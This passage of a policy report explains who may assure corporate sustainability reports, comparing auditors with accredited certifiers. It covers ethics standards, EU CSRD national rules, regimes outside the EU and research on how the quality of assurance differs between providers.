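Several of these demands fall outside the equivalence test in ISSA 5000, which covers ethics and quality management. Neither IESSA nor ISQM 1 requires anyone to pass an examination or submit to a public regulator. National laws and professional institutes impose those obligations on auditors. A verifier could therefore comply fully with IESSA and ISQM 1 and still fall short of what ACCA and the audit regulators mean by a level playing field. Only legislators can settle whether verifiers should have the same obligations as auditors.

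IESBA received 89 letters on its draft of IESSA. The respondents included securities and audit regulators, national standard setters, accountancy bodies, accounting firms and providers from outside the profession. IESBA's staff do not list investors among them. One international regulatory body wanted the strict independence rules to cover all legally required sustainability assurance, even on a single metric. IESBA refused because it thought this would burden small firms and might hold back a developing market.

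Certifiers and accreditors hold that a working system already exists. Emanuele Riva, then chair of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), said in a statement published by the IAASB (2025) that accredited bodies had verified environmental and social information "for years, even in regulated areas". ISO similarly says in the introduction to its final draft that tools for reliable assessment "currently exist". In a January 2025 draft, ISO also acknowledged that a standardised process for verifying sustainability information was lacking. It had dropped that sentence by August, presumably because its new series was meant to supply the process.

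The certifiers' argument is strong for emissions, because accreditors have observed verifiers at work for many years. It is weaker for a full sustainability report, because a greenhouse gas accreditation does not cover most of the report. An accreditor that assesses a firm against ISO's impartiality rules also has no reason to ask whether one client supplies a fifth of the firm's fees.

### A yardstick made for auditors

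Certifiers can also object that the benchmark itself is tied to the accountancy profession. IESBA's name ends in "for Accountants", and IESSA is Part 5 of a code for professional accountants. According to a fact sheet from the IAASB and IESBA, permission to reproduce and translate the two boards' standards is handled by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), whose members are accountancy bodies. The accreditors had to seek an intellectual property agreement with IFAC when they wanted to use the IAASB's standards in their own work.

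The boards reply that they do not answer to IFAC. They belong to a separate foundation, and the Public Interest Oversight Board certified that it had followed the development of IESSA throughout, as it did with ISSA 5000. IESBA also held roundtables and consulted a group of sustainability specialists. It put IESSA inside its existing code partly because some countries would have needed a lengthy legal process to adopt a separate one. It acknowledged that engineers and lawyers have their own professional codes, but said they must follow IESSA as well.

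Outside oversight is good evidence that the process was open, but not that the financial audit was the right model, a choice that settled much of the content. The services IESSA bans include tax planning, legal advice, litigation support and dealing in the client's shares. The list resembles what a large accounting network sells, and an engineering consultancy sells few of these services. However, the bans on preparing sustainability data and designing information systems affect a consultancy directly, and they address the conflict that would most worry a reader of its report.

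The rules are sometimes stricter for accountants than for other providers. For engagements outside the strict independence rules, such as the single figure sent to a ministry, accountants must follow Part 4B of the code. In joint guidance of June 2025, the IAASB and IESBA only "encourage" other providers to do so. An engineer doing that job still has to be objective, but she does not have to follow Part 4B's detailed independence rules unless a national regulator makes them compulsory. Some respondents complained about this. IESBA answered that it would be premature to impose Part 4B on people outside the profession, and planned further work on rules for everyone.

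### Who would notice a breach?

The IAASB closed one obvious loophole by requiring an authority, rather than the firm itself, to decide whether the firm's rules are equivalent. Diolas, ACCA's head of audit and assurance, welcomed ISSA 5000 in an article that set out the two conditions for using it but did not mention this requirement. If a specialist at an accountancy body can leave it out, a busy company choosing a provider may well overlook it. The best protection is probably the assurance report, where the provider has to name the authority.

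The lack of inspection is harder to fix, because the boards leave supervision to national regulators. Accountancy Europe's demand for public oversight is strongest on this point, and so is the accreditors' case, since an accredited verifier at least gets regular visits under its own system. An accreditor that also checked compliance with IESSA and ISQM 1 would answer both complaints.

IESSA gives outsiders a little to check for themselves. If a public interest entity does not disclose what it pays the provider, the provider must. Providers also have to check one another's independence. If an audit firm assuring the haulage company's report wants to rely on an accredited verifier's separate opinion on a subsidiary's emissions, the firm must first, under the joint guidance, ask the verifier to confirm that it meets IESSA's independence requirements for that subsidiary. Without that confirmation,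 the firm can't use the opinion. Verifiers who have never tried to use ISSA 5000 may therefore have to meet IESSA's independence requirements.

If the same verifier carries out agreed-upon procedures and reports only facts, IESBA sets no independence requirement for it, because IESBA thought such requirements inappropriate for work that is not assurance. The audit firm only has to judge what steps, if any, it needs to take before using the work. The verifier's factual report may therefore be easier to use than its full opinion, even though the opinion involved more work and a firmer commitment. Some verifiers will surely notice that this makes the factual report more convenient for their customers.

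### The cost for small firms

A firm with £2 million in annual fees reaches the 15% limit with one client paying £300,000, while a network with £2 billion would need a client paying £300 million. Rotation is also harder on small firms, because the leader must step down after seven years and a small consultancy may have nobody else qualified to lead the work. The strict limits apply only to public interest entities, but these are the clients most likely to need assurance on a full report.

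IESBA replies that the rules are proportionate. A firm that works for unlisted companies is exempt from the fee limit, the rotation periods and many of the bans. IESBA has also reduced the burden where work extends to a client's suppliers. Many respondents had warned that a large company may have too many suppliers, in too many layers, for anyone to trace every relationship between them and the provider. IESBA dropped a proposed check on these relationships when the provider uses another practitioner's work at a supplier. The provider can instead review that practitioner's statement of independence. The independence rules do not apply to assurance work at suppliers until July 2028.

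These concessions will help a regional consultancy with unlisted clients, but they don't resolve the complaint of a specialist firm with one large listed client. IESBA could hardly exempt that firm, since the fee limit is meant for providers that depend on a single client to survive. IESBA put readers' interests ahead of small firms' interests where the two conflicted.

### Attempts to join the two systems

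Accreditors have tried to settle the question through cooperation. In 2024 the IAF sent IESBA a letter of intent proposing joint work on ethics and competence for both accountancy firms and verification bodies. It exchanged similar letters with the IAASB, which became public that November. By then, experts from the IAF, ISO and other certification organisations had analysed ISSA 5000 and its supporting standards to confirm that accreditation bodies could meet their requirements. At a meeting in Milan, the group discussed a possible scheme combining ISSA 5000 with ISO/IEC 17029 and the ISO standards on emissions and sustainability information.

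Such a scheme would let an accreditor test a verifier against both sets of rules in one visit. Its legal value would still depend on whether each country recognised its own accreditor as an appropriate authority.

ISO has since published an annex that matches the vocabulary of ISO/IEC with that of ISSA 5000. The annex is in Part 1 of *Sustainability information* (2026), which ISO published together with the standard for verification bodies, and it should spare accountants and verifiers some confusion when they use each other's work. It compares only terms, so an authority asked to judge whether the two systems are equivalent would still have to decide what to do about fees, rotation and the sale of other services.

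## Which countries let non-auditors assure sustainability reports?

Most EU countries let only auditors assure sustainability reports. By November 2025, 20 of the 27 member states had passed laws on who may do this work, and only Denmark, France, Greece and Lithuania clearly admitted anyone else. Outside the EU, Australia also reserves the work for auditors, Singapore has decided to admit accredited certifiers, and Japan and the United Kingdom have drawn up plans for registers that any profession could join.

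### The auditor by default, and two options

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2464 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires large companies to report on sustainability and to obtain limited assurance on the report. Member states implement the directive through their own laws and have a choice about who may provide the assurance.

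By default, a company's statutory auditor, who already audits its accounts, assures its sustainability report. A state may also let companies appoint a different auditor or an independent assurance services provider (IASP), the legal term for an accredited firm from outside the audit profession. A state that allows IASPs must also allow other auditors. If a state takes up neither option, a company can get a different provider only by changing its statutory auditor.

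The opinion covers far more than emissions. The provider must conclude whether the report follows the European reporting standards and whether the company used a proper process to decide what to report. It must also check the digital tags that make the report machine-readable and the company's figures on how much of its business counts as environmentally sustainable under EU rules.

The financial auditor still has a role when another firm assures the sustainability report. According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation of certain legal provisions in Directive 2013/34/EU* (2024), a set of official answers to common questions, the auditor must state whether the accounts agree with the management report, which contains the sustainability report. The two firms should therefore be able to exchange confidential information. The Commission adds that the Audit Directive,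 the EU's main law on auditors, does not regulate how the fees for the two jobs relate to each other. An auditor who does both jobs can offer a discount on the pair, which an engineering firm cannot.

### What a certifier must do to become an IASP

An independent assurance services provider (IASP) is a certifier, verifier or similar body that an accreditor has approved specifically to assure sustainability reports, under the EU's 2008 accreditation regulation. An engineering firm accredited only for greenhouse gas statements would have to show its accreditor that it can assure the whole report.

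Accreditation alone does not admit the firm either. The state must hold IASPs to requirements equivalent to those that the Audit Directive sets for auditors who assure sustainability reports. The European Union names eight subjects in particular:

- training and examination
- continuing education
- quality assurance systems
- ethics, independence, objectivity, confidentiality and professional secrecy
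- appointment and dismissal
- investigations and sanctions
- the organisation of the firm's work, including its staff, resources and client files
- reporting of irregularities

Here the EU goes further than the equivalence test in ISSA 5000 and gives the audit regulators most of what they asked for. An independent assurance services provider (IASP) must also follow the same assurance standards as an auditor, and the client's audit committee, if it has one, must monitor the IASP's independence.

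Beyond the eight subjects, the European Commission thinks IASPs should also meet registration requirements equivalent to those for auditors. It accepts that an individual can become an IASP, although the 2008 regulation refers only to bodies, and that firms from outside the EU can qualify where a member state's trade commitments allow it. Both positions stretch the regulation, which the Commission justifies by reasoning that IASPs were never within its intended scope. The Commission's notice is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

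The transitional rules favoured auditors. Anyone who had become an auditor before 2024 could assure sustainability reports without the new examination and practical training, as long as they acquired the knowledge through continuing education. Certifiers got the same exemption only if they already held accreditation for sustainability assurance on 1 January 2024, or were seeking it on that date and obtained it by 1 January 2026. The earliest national law in Accountancy Europe's *CSRD transposition tracker* (2025) is France's, of 6 December 2023, so few certifiers in other countries can have had a scheme to apply to by 1 January 2024.

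From 6 January 2027, any member state that admits its own IASPs must also admit those established in other member states. The home state supervises them unless the host state chooses to, in which case the host may not treat them more strictly than its own IASPs or auditors. The Commission confirms that a state that does not admit its own IASPs can keep foreign ones out. If the engineering firm became an IASP in France, it could sign an opinion in Denmark but not in Ireland.

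Even in countries where only auditors may assure sustainability reports, accredited verifiers can check some of the information in a report, though they can't sign the opinion on the whole. Where EU law requires an accredited third party to check part of a company's sustainability information, the company must publish that party's report. The Commission gives greenhouse gas emissions as an example. Companies may also include material from their reports under EMAS, the EU's voluntary environmental management scheme. An environmental verifier validates those reports, and the Commission treats the validation as at least equal to limited assurance.

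### Which member states opened the work

Accountancy Europe profiled the laws of 17 EU member states and Norway as they stood on 5 September 2025. Four of the 18 countries admitted independent assurance services providers (IASPs). Twelve admitted only auditors but let a company use its own or another one. Bulgaria and Romania allowed only the company's own auditor.

*Sustainability assurance landscape after the CSRD* (Sabbatucci, Guidi and Giuliani, 2026) covers more countries and includes draft laws. Its survey and the tracker together show the following for November 2025.

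| National choice | Member states |
|---|---|
| Auditors and IASPs | Denmark, France, Lithuania |
| Auditors at first, IASPs from 2027 | Greece |
| Auditors only | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Disputed | Romania |
| Draft law that would admit IASPs | Germany, Spain |
| Draft law for auditors or accountants only | Austria, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
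| No law or draft | Malta, Portugal |

Sabbatucci and colleagues disagree with Accountancy Europe about Romania and Denmark. In Romania, Sabbatucci and colleagues found that accredited bodies might be eligible, while Accountancy Europe listed only the company's own auditor. In Denmark, Sabbatucci and colleagues report that companies may not use their existing auditor for the sustainability report, while Accountancy Europe reports that they may. Accountancy Europe's reading on Denmark fits the CSRD better, because the directive makes the existing auditor the default and gives states no express option to exclude it.

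The count has probably changed since. Austria and Malta completed their laws by early 2026, according to Cullen International's *CSRD Austria and Malta finalise national transposition* (2026). Austria's draft had reserved the work for auditors but left open admitting IASPs later. Germany matters most for certifiers because it has the EU's largest economy. A draft there can still change before it becomes law.

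All four open states rely on their audit supervisors to oversee IASPs, and none appears to have created a separate supervisor for them. In Denmark this is the Danish Business Authority, with a disciplinary board for auditors. In Lithuania, a public authority supervises assurance for public interest entities, and the Lithuanian Chamber of Auditors supervises the rest. A Lithuanian certifier that works for unlisted companies may therefore be supervised by its competitors' professional body, which could discourage certifiers from entering the market.

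### France, Greece and Ireland

France was the first member state to pass a law, and it let non-auditors do the work from the start. A certifier must get accreditation from Cofrac, the national accreditor, and then register with the Haute Autorité de l'Audit (H2A), which also supervises auditors. H2A has issued its own guidance on limited assurance. Accountancy Europe reports that a manager who fails to appoint a provider risks two years in prison and a €30,000 fine, and one who obstructs the provider's checks risks five years and €75,000.

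France most likely let non-auditors give the CSRD opinion because certifiers and auditors had already shared a similar market for about a decade. Since the early 2010s, France had required large companies to have an accredited "independent third-party body" check their social and environmental reporting, and audit firms also needed the accreditation to do this work. A law that reserved the CSRD opinion for auditors would have pushed out firms that were already doing similar work lawfully.

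Greece's law of December 2024 initially let only auditors assure sustainability reports, and Sabbatucci and colleagues found that it admits independent assurance services providers (IASPs) from 2027. The Hellenic Accounting and Auditing Standards Oversight Board supervises providers and can fine an audit firm up to €500,000. Whatever the government's motive for the delay, it gives the accreditor time to build a scheme and the supervisor time to learn about firms it has never inspected. It also means that Greek certifiers will enter the market in the same year as certifiers from the rest of the EU. A small Athens firm could therefore compete with Bureau Veritas or DNV, two of the world's largest certifiers, before it has signed its first opinion.

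Ireland considered admitting independent assurance services providers (IASPs) but decided against it. In June 2023, the responsible minister told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that his department had asked for views on this and other options and had received 34 detailed submissions. He expressed no preference. The regulations of July 2024 admitted only the company's auditor or another auditor, overseen by the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority.

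That outcome was at least simple. The Irish supervisor already registered auditors and inspected their files, so it could extend its existing system to about 1,500 reporting companies. Admitting IASPs would have required an accreditation scheme, an equivalent examination and a disciplinary process for what might have been very few firms. Any small member state would face the same trade-off, because the cost of admitting IASPs is largely fixed and the benefit depends on how many apply.

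### What changed for IASPs in 2026

*Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus directive, cut back the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive but did not change its rules on independent assurance services providers (IASPs). Member states may still let IASPs assure sustainability reports, and cross-border access still begins in January 2027. Other changes will still affect IASPs.

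The biggest obstacle for non-auditors is the loss of customers. Accountancy Europe's *CSRD transposition overview* (2025) estimated that the original rules covered more than 42,500 companies. Under the Omnibus directive, a company or group has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million. With fewer engagements to compete for, a certifier has less reason to pay for accreditation and examinations. The largest companies also tend to have the most complicated reports, which suits large audit networks and the biggest certifiers better than regional consultancies.

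Companies that no longer have to report can still choose a certifier, however, because the CSRD does not regulate voluntary reports. A mid-sized Irish manufacturer that wants assurance can hire one even though Irish law would have barred certifiers from the compulsory work. Sabbatucci and colleagues expect this to give IASPs more openings in the closed countries, in a market much like the one before the CSRD. They also expect both professions to invest less in training. The overall effect on certifiers is mixed, since their share of the compulsory work may stay small but there is now less of that work.

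Lawmakers also made approval easier for audit firms. A firm now needs only one partner with the full qualifications for sustainability assurance to lead the work, in place of wider conditions on its staff, owners and managers. The Omnibus directive has no matching relief for IASPs. A government could reasonably relax its rules for them too, since the Audit Directive is the benchmark for their requirements, but it would have to do so on its own initiative. An engineering firm can't become an audit firm just by hiring an auditor, because people or firms qualified for financial audits must still hold a majority of an audit firm's votes.

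Providers from outside the EU received a much larger concession. Until the end of the decade, a non-EU audit firm that assures the report of a foreign company with securities listed in the EU can register by supplying information about itself, including the standards it applied and how it controls quality. It is exempt from the usual conditions and from EU oversight. Accredited certifiers in Ireland, by contrast, cannot assure an Irish company's report.

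IASPs are also waiting for a common standard for limited assurance, which the Commission must adopt by 1 July 2027, nine months later than first planned. The Commission no longer has to adopt a standard for reasonable assurance afterwards. The legal text describes procedures for "the auditor(s) and the audit firm(s)", but the CSRD requires IASPs to comply with the same article, so the standard will bind them too. Responsible Investor's *‘Very important’ for independent providers to be able to work on CSRD* reports that the Commission wants a standard suitable for both groups.

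Until a common assurance standard applies, each state may set its own. Estonia, Hungary, Ireland and Slovakia use ISAE 3000, Czechia lists both ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000, and Bulgaria has no standard of its own. For about six months of 2027, IASPs will probably be able to work across borders without a common standard. A certifier that wants to sign in four countries may have to learn several methods, while its potential market is only a handful of states.

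Governments that exclude IASPs could reconsider when they amend their laws, which every EU government must do by 19 March 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026). In Belgium, which excludes IASPs, ministers approved a preliminary draft law in March 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU CSRD and Omnibus I transposition tracker*. Neither Belgium nor the other states that exclude IASPs have to reconsider, and the smaller market weakens the case for the expense of admitting them.

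### Six jurisdictions outside the EU

The comparison below shows the rules as of early 2026. Those in New Zealand and California cover only greenhouse gas emissions, and Singapore's compulsory assurance will start with emissions.

| Place | Who may sign | Standard | Who registers providers | Who inspects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The company's financial auditor | ASSA 5000, the local version of ISSA 5000 | ASIC, the companies and securities regulator | ASIC |
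| Singapore (planned) | Registered audit firms and accredited testing and certification firms | Local version of ISSA 5000, or ISO 14064-3 | ACRA, the accounting regulator, for audit firms; the national accreditor for others | The same two bodies |
| Japan (planned) | Any firm on a new register | A standard in line with ISSA 5000 | The financial regulator | The financial regulator |
| United Kingdom (voluntary) | Anyone | Free choice; a UK version of ISSA 5000 exists | Nobody; the government has proposed a voluntary register | Nobody has this specific task |
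| New Zealand | Any competent and independent practitioner | NZ SAE 1, with an accountants' emissions standard or ISO 14064-3 | Nobody | No dedicated inspector |
| California | Any independent provider with significant experience of emissions | Recognised professional standards | Nobody under this law | No dedicated inspector |

Australia has the strictest rule of the six. It made climate reports compulsory for its largest companies from January 2025, and a second group follows for financial years starting from July 2026. The auditor of a company's accounts must also audit its climate report. The audit at first covers only part of the report and gives limited assurance, but it must give reasonable assurance on the whole report for financial years starting from July 2030. Engineers can contribute only as the auditor's experts, although Australia has long let them register as lead auditors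 under a separate scheme for greenhouse and energy data. The government evidently trusts engineers to check emissions, but preferred to have one auditor sign off everything a company tells investors.

Singapore's plan resembles the French system but sets less demanding conditions for certifiers. An accredited certification firm could sign under the ISO method it already uses, without first showing that its rules match the auditors' in eight areas. This is easier to defend because compulsory assurance will begin with only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which such firms know best. In August 2025 the authorities postponed compulsory assurance for listed companies by two years, to financial years from 2029.

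Japan intends to have a single register for audit firms and other assurance providers. In early 2026, a working group of its Financial Services Agency recommended admitting both on the same terms, with inspection by the authorities. Assurance would become compulsory a year after reporting does, starting with the largest listed companies for the financial year ending March 2028.

In June 2025 the British government proposed a similar but voluntary register, to be run by a new audit regulator. Providers from any profession could join if they accepted the register's standards and oversight, and companies could still hire a firm that had not joined. In January 2026 the government dropped the bill that would have created the new regulator, which left the existing regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, as the obvious candidate to run the register. The same month the Financial Conduct Authority,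 which regulates listed companies, proposed that they should disclose whether they have obtained assurance, without requiring them to obtain it.

New Zealand and California have gone furthest in opening the work to non-auditors, largely because they have not yet decided how to control it. New Zealand has required assurance on emissions since late 2024. Its standard sets conditions on ethics, independence and quality that both accountants and engineers can meet, but nobody checks whether a firm meets them before it signs. In October 2025 the government said it would raise the threshold for listed companies from a market value of NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion, which means far fewer companies will need a provider.

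California's law applies to companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state. It says in general terms that the assurance provider must be independent, competent and experienced in emissions work. The law called for limited assurance from 2026, but the California Air Resources Board decided not to require it for the first reports, due in August 2026. The board follows a stricter model under the state's older scheme for industrial emissions, where it accredits verifiers itself.

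### Three ways to control entry

These countries follow three models. Some reserve the work for auditors, some admit accredited bodies through a separate approval route, and some put every provider on one register.

Australia, Ireland and most of the EU reserve sustainability assurance for auditors. This model is the cheapest to run because the supervisor, examinations and disciplinary process already exist. It also lets one firm compare the sustainability report with the accounts. But technical specialists can take part only if an auditor hires them. The model works badly if auditors lack the expertise to question those specialists, or if a few audit networks hold nearly all the large clients and independence rules bar several of them from a given engagement.

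France, Denmark and Lithuania let auditors assure sustainability reports and have a separate route for accredited bodies, as Singapore plans to do. Each firm can build on a system it already knows, but it is hard to keep the two routes equally demanding. If the certifiers' route is easier, auditors will complain, with some justification, that they face stricter rules for signing the same reports. In the EU the greater risk is that the certifiers' route is too expensive. A certifier there needs accreditation and must also meet requirements equivalent to an auditor's, so it pays for two systems while an auditor pays for one. A country can therefore allow certifiers by law and still have almost none signing reports.

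Japan plans a single register of assurance providers, and the UK has proposed one. The regulator would set one list of conditions and inspect everyone on the register against it, which removes the need to compare one profession's entry requirements with another's. The regulator could also act as the "appropriate authority" that ISSA 5000 requires and decide once, for all applicants, whether the ISO rules on ethics and quality are demanding enough. Each certifier would then not have to find an authority willing to decide. But the regulator would need new legal powers and inspectors who understand both audit files and emissions data, and neither country had a register in operation in early 2026. The UK register would also be voluntary, so a firm that fears inspection could stay off it.

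New Zealand and California fit none of the three. They set conditions for providers, but no body checks that providers meet them, so each company has to judge for itself whether the firm it would pay is competent and independent. That may be tolerable for a few years for a single emissions figure, which another verifier could recalculate from the same fuel bills. It would be much harder to defend for a claim that outsiders cannot check.

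## Do accountants and other providers give different assurance?

Accounting firms and other providers probably give somewhat different assurance, but research has not shown whose is better. In some studies, companies that hired accounting firms corrected more errors in their earlier reports. But the best evidence that assurance improves emissions figures comes largely from the United States, where engineers and consultants provide most of the assurance. Companies also choose their own providers, so a difference in results may be due to the companies rather than their providers.

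### Market shares

Most figures on market share come from accountants. Every year the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accountancy bodies, AICPA and CIMA, survey the sustainability reports of the largest companies in the main economies. The latest survey covers the 2024 reports of 1,400 companies in 22 jurisdictions. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), a press release on the results, gives audit firms' share of assurance engagements as 59% and quotes an AICPA and CIMA executive who calls the growing use of audit firms "a good sign for capital markets and investors". The three bodies have an interest in that message, but anyone can check the count against the published reports.

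Even after the latest rise, audit firms have a smaller share of the market than they had in 2019. IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023) puts their share at 63% in 2019, 61% in 2020 and 57% in 2021. Press Portal's *More Global Companies Seek Assurance on Sustainability Reporting* (2025), which carried the sponsors' announcement from the year before the latest one, puts it at 58% for 2022 and 55% for 2023.

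Part of the rise may also come from counting reports instead of companies. *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026) notes that other providers issued fewer reports per company. Suppose five companies use audit firms, which issue one report each, and five use consultancies, which issue two each. Audit firms then issue a third of the reports. If the consultancies merge each pair of reports into one, the audit firms' share rises to half, although no company has changed provider.

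Accountants' share of assurance work differs widely between countries. In 2021 other providers did most of the work in Hong Kong, India, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in any of the four EU countries surveyed. For the first reports under the CSRD, 263 of 268 large European companies used the firm that audited their accounts. None used an independent assurance services provider, although a few countries allow it.

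Audit firms do a minority of sustainability assurance in the United States, but their share is growing. It rose from 23% in 2022 to 28% in 2023, according to AICPA & CIMA, and to 32% in 2024. *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention* (Gelfand, 2024) describes a study in which Brandon Gipper of Stanford and two colleagues collected 4,000 reports that 750 large US companies published between 2010 and 2020. Accounting firms did less than 20% of the assurance in 2020, and environmental engineers and consultants did most of the rest.

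The United Kingdom lies in between. The FRC's *Assurance of Sustainability Reporting Market Study Final Report* (2025) counted 59 assurance providers in 2023 to companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London. Forty of them did only one or two engagements. The Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had 40% of the work, up from 33% in 2019, and other audit firms had 4%. Between 2022 and 2023, fourteen companies switched from another kind of provider to an audit firm, and six switched the other way.

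Convenience may explain much of this shift. Companies increasingly publish sustainability information in their annual reports, and IFAC found that when they have that information assured, they overwhelmingly use their financial auditor. Accountants' growing market share is therefore weak evidence that they do better work.

### Errors that companies later corrected

Researchers seldom see a provider's working papers, so they look for signs of good work in what companies publish. A common sign is a restatement, in which a company changes a figure from an earlier report. Some restatements correct errors, while others reflect a new method or a wider scope.

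*Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) summarises a study by Po-Chang Chen, Brian Ballou and two colleagues. They examined 2,339 sustainability reports from 42 countries, which the accounting firm KPMG had gathered for its 2011 and 2013 surveys. Of these reports, 848 had assurance, and accounting firms provided it for 530. The odds that a company restated to correct an error were 2.08 times as high with an accounting firm as with another provider. If 3% of the other providers' clients made such a correction, about 6% of the accounting firms' clients would. Chen and colleagues conclude that accountants find errors that others miss and stop them from recurring. They give the example of Givaudan, which corrected its 2014 figures for energy and carbon dioxide and credited EY's assurance work with finding the mistakes.

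That estimate depends on only about 57 reports. Chen and colleagues measured error correction using only reports that corrected errors and nothing else, which made up 12% of the 472 reports with restatements. Two of the four researchers also hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte. This is a reason to want confirmation from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

*Choice of Assurance Provider and Impact on Quality of Sustainability Reporting* (Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that clients of accounting firms in 32 countries corrected more errors and changed more of their metrics. It made little difference whether the accounting firm also audited the company's accounts, which is relevant in the EU, where the company's own auditor is the default. But the study drew on the same KPMG surveys, so its results are not independent confirmation.

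In the United States, Michelon, Patten and Romi (2018), in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, got a different answer. They searched 1,200 reports by S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2014 and found 177 with a restatement, 116 of which corrected an error. The odds of an error correction were 3.77 times as high for assured companies as for unassured ones, but accounting firms and consultancies did equally well. Consultancies' clients, unlike accounting firms' clients, were more likely than unassured companies to restate by less than 5%. They were also more likely to restate because of a new method, though the statistical support for this is weak. Some restatements in the sample were as small as 0.02%.

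Michelon and colleagues suggest an explanation: in a young market, providers gain when clients and the public see errors in sustainability reports, because the errors show that the reports need checking. Providers whose clients had restated their reports were more likely to gain clients the following year, so restatements may partly serve to advertise the providers' services.

Restatements are ambiguous in another way too. Suppose the haulage company's assurance provider finds a missing depot, and the company corrects last year's diesel figure. The provider deserves credit for finding the depot now, but if it also assured last year's figure, it missed the depot then. If another provider's client restates nothing, its figures may have been right, or the provider may not have looked hard. Some restatements have nothing to do with assurance. Michelon and colleagues found that 25 of 99 assured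 reports with restatements changed figures outside the scope of the assurance.

### Emissions figures

*Carbon Accounting Quality*, by Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, uses a more direct measure. It estimates what each company should emit, given its industry and level of production, and treats a large gap between that estimate and the reported figure as a sign of poor carbon accounting. Gelfand reports that, by this measure, assurance improved the quality of Scope 1 figures by 26% and Scope 2 figures by 34%, and that more thorough assurance had a stronger effect.

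An unusually clean factory would also be far from its estimate, so a large gap can reflect good performance rather than bad accounting. The result still suggests that non-accountants' checks were useful, since they did most of the assurance in the US data and an average improvement of this size would be hard to explain if their work had no effect. It doesn't show that they did better than accounting firms would have done.

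Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures*, also used restatements, but in the opposite sense, as evidence that the original figure was wrong and that any earlier assurance had therefore failed. They counted revisions of at least 5% to reported Scope 1 emissions at 439 listed US companies from 2011 to 2023. In March 2021 the SEC, the US securities regulator, asked for comments on climate reporting, and companies could see that compulsory rules might follow. The share of companies restating in a given year rose from 2.6% before the request to 12.2% from 2021 onwards. Companies that already had assurance were less likely than others to revise their emissions upwards, which suggests that fewer of them had been understating. They were equally likely to revise downwards.

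So Chen and colleagues treat more restatements as a sign of a good provider, while Aobdia and colleagues treat fewer as the sign. Both could be right, since a competent provider may uncover old errors in its first years and then prevent new ones. But the number of restatements alone isn't enough to tell a good provider in its first year from a poor one in its fifth.

The level of reported emissions is no better a guide. *On the importance of assurance in carbon accounting* found that assured companies report 9.5% more carbon relative to their size than unassured peers. Unassured companies may leave emissions out, or heavy emitters may be more likely to buy assurance.

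### Companies choose their provider

Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009) studied 2,113 companies from 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. They modelled whether a company buys assurance and then whether it chooses an auditor to provide it. They expected both decisions to depend on the company, its industry and its country, and found that companies seeking credibility were more likely to buy assurance. This early study explains which companies buy assurance and from whom, but does not measure how well the providers do the work.

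Later studies of the same choice have had mixed results. *Causes and Consequences of Choosing Different Assurance Providers* (Perego, 2009) found that, in a sample of 136 companies, those from countries with weaker governance were more likely to hire a Big Four firm. A study reviewed by Sabbatucci and colleagues found that companies prefer accounting firms when they value integrity and reputation most. *Sustainability assurance and provider choice* (Hay and colleagues, 2023) pooled two decades of this research because the findings conflicted.

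Providers are hard to compare fairly because they may have different kinds of clients. For example, a large company with a careful finance department might hire its auditor, while a small company with one overworked sustainability manager hires a consultancy. If the large company corrects three old errors and the small one corrects none, the auditor will appear better at finding errors, even though the finance department may have found all three itself. Researchers can adjust for company size and industry, but they usually can't see how careful a company's staff are.

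Several studies reduce this problem for the choice of whether to get assurance. Michelon and colleagues matched 186 assured reports with 186 unassured ones from similar companies, but matching helps only with differences that appear in the data. Gipper and colleagues found that quality improved only for the scope of emissions that the provider had checked, whereas a company that was careful in general would probably have reported both scopes well. They also found that companies' carbon accounting improved after France, Italy and Spain made assurance compulsory. Aobdia and colleagues followed the same companies over time and compared them with private ones, which the SEC doesn't oversee. But the companies in their sample had still chosen whether to buy assurance before 2021.

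None of these methods addresses how companies choose between an accountant and an engineer. To address it, researchers would need a case where similar companies used different professions for reasons unrelated to their reporting. Australia's decision to reserve climate assurance for financial auditors might provide one, if enough companies there had to replace an engineering firm.

### Wording and price

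Some researchers avoid the problem of unseen errors by grading the assurance report itself, with conflicting results. Sabbatucci and colleagues cite two studies in which auditors wrote better reports than other providers, and one, by Perego, in which the Big Four's reports had weaker recommendations and opinions. They also cite research in which accountants followed the prescribed elements of a report more closely, while other providers included more of the environmental risk information that readers wanted.

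These grades measure how well a provider writes and how closely it follows a template. A standard limited assurance conclusion would read the same whether the team had traced a hundred invoices or done almost no checking. Even the stated level of assurance can mislead. In the US sample, Michelon and colleagues found that reports giving "moderate" or "reasonable" assurance came almost entirely from consultancies, and thought these labels probably meant the same as an accountant's "limited". A researcher who took the labels literally would conclude that consultancies had done more work.

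Price is hardly more informative, because it doesn't show how many errors the provider caught. Accounting firms charge much more than other providers, according to Michelon and colleagues. A higher fee may pay for more hours of testing, but it may also pay for a famous name or for partners' time at a large network's rates. An auditor who already knows the client's systems might also need fewer hours than a newcomer to do the same work.

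### Method, reputation and subject knowledge

One explanation for any difference is that accountants bring a tested method. The two studies based on KPMG's surveys fit this explanation. So does the finding that accounting firms' clients were no more likely than unassured companies to make trivial restatements, since financial auditors are used to judging whether an error is large enough to matter.

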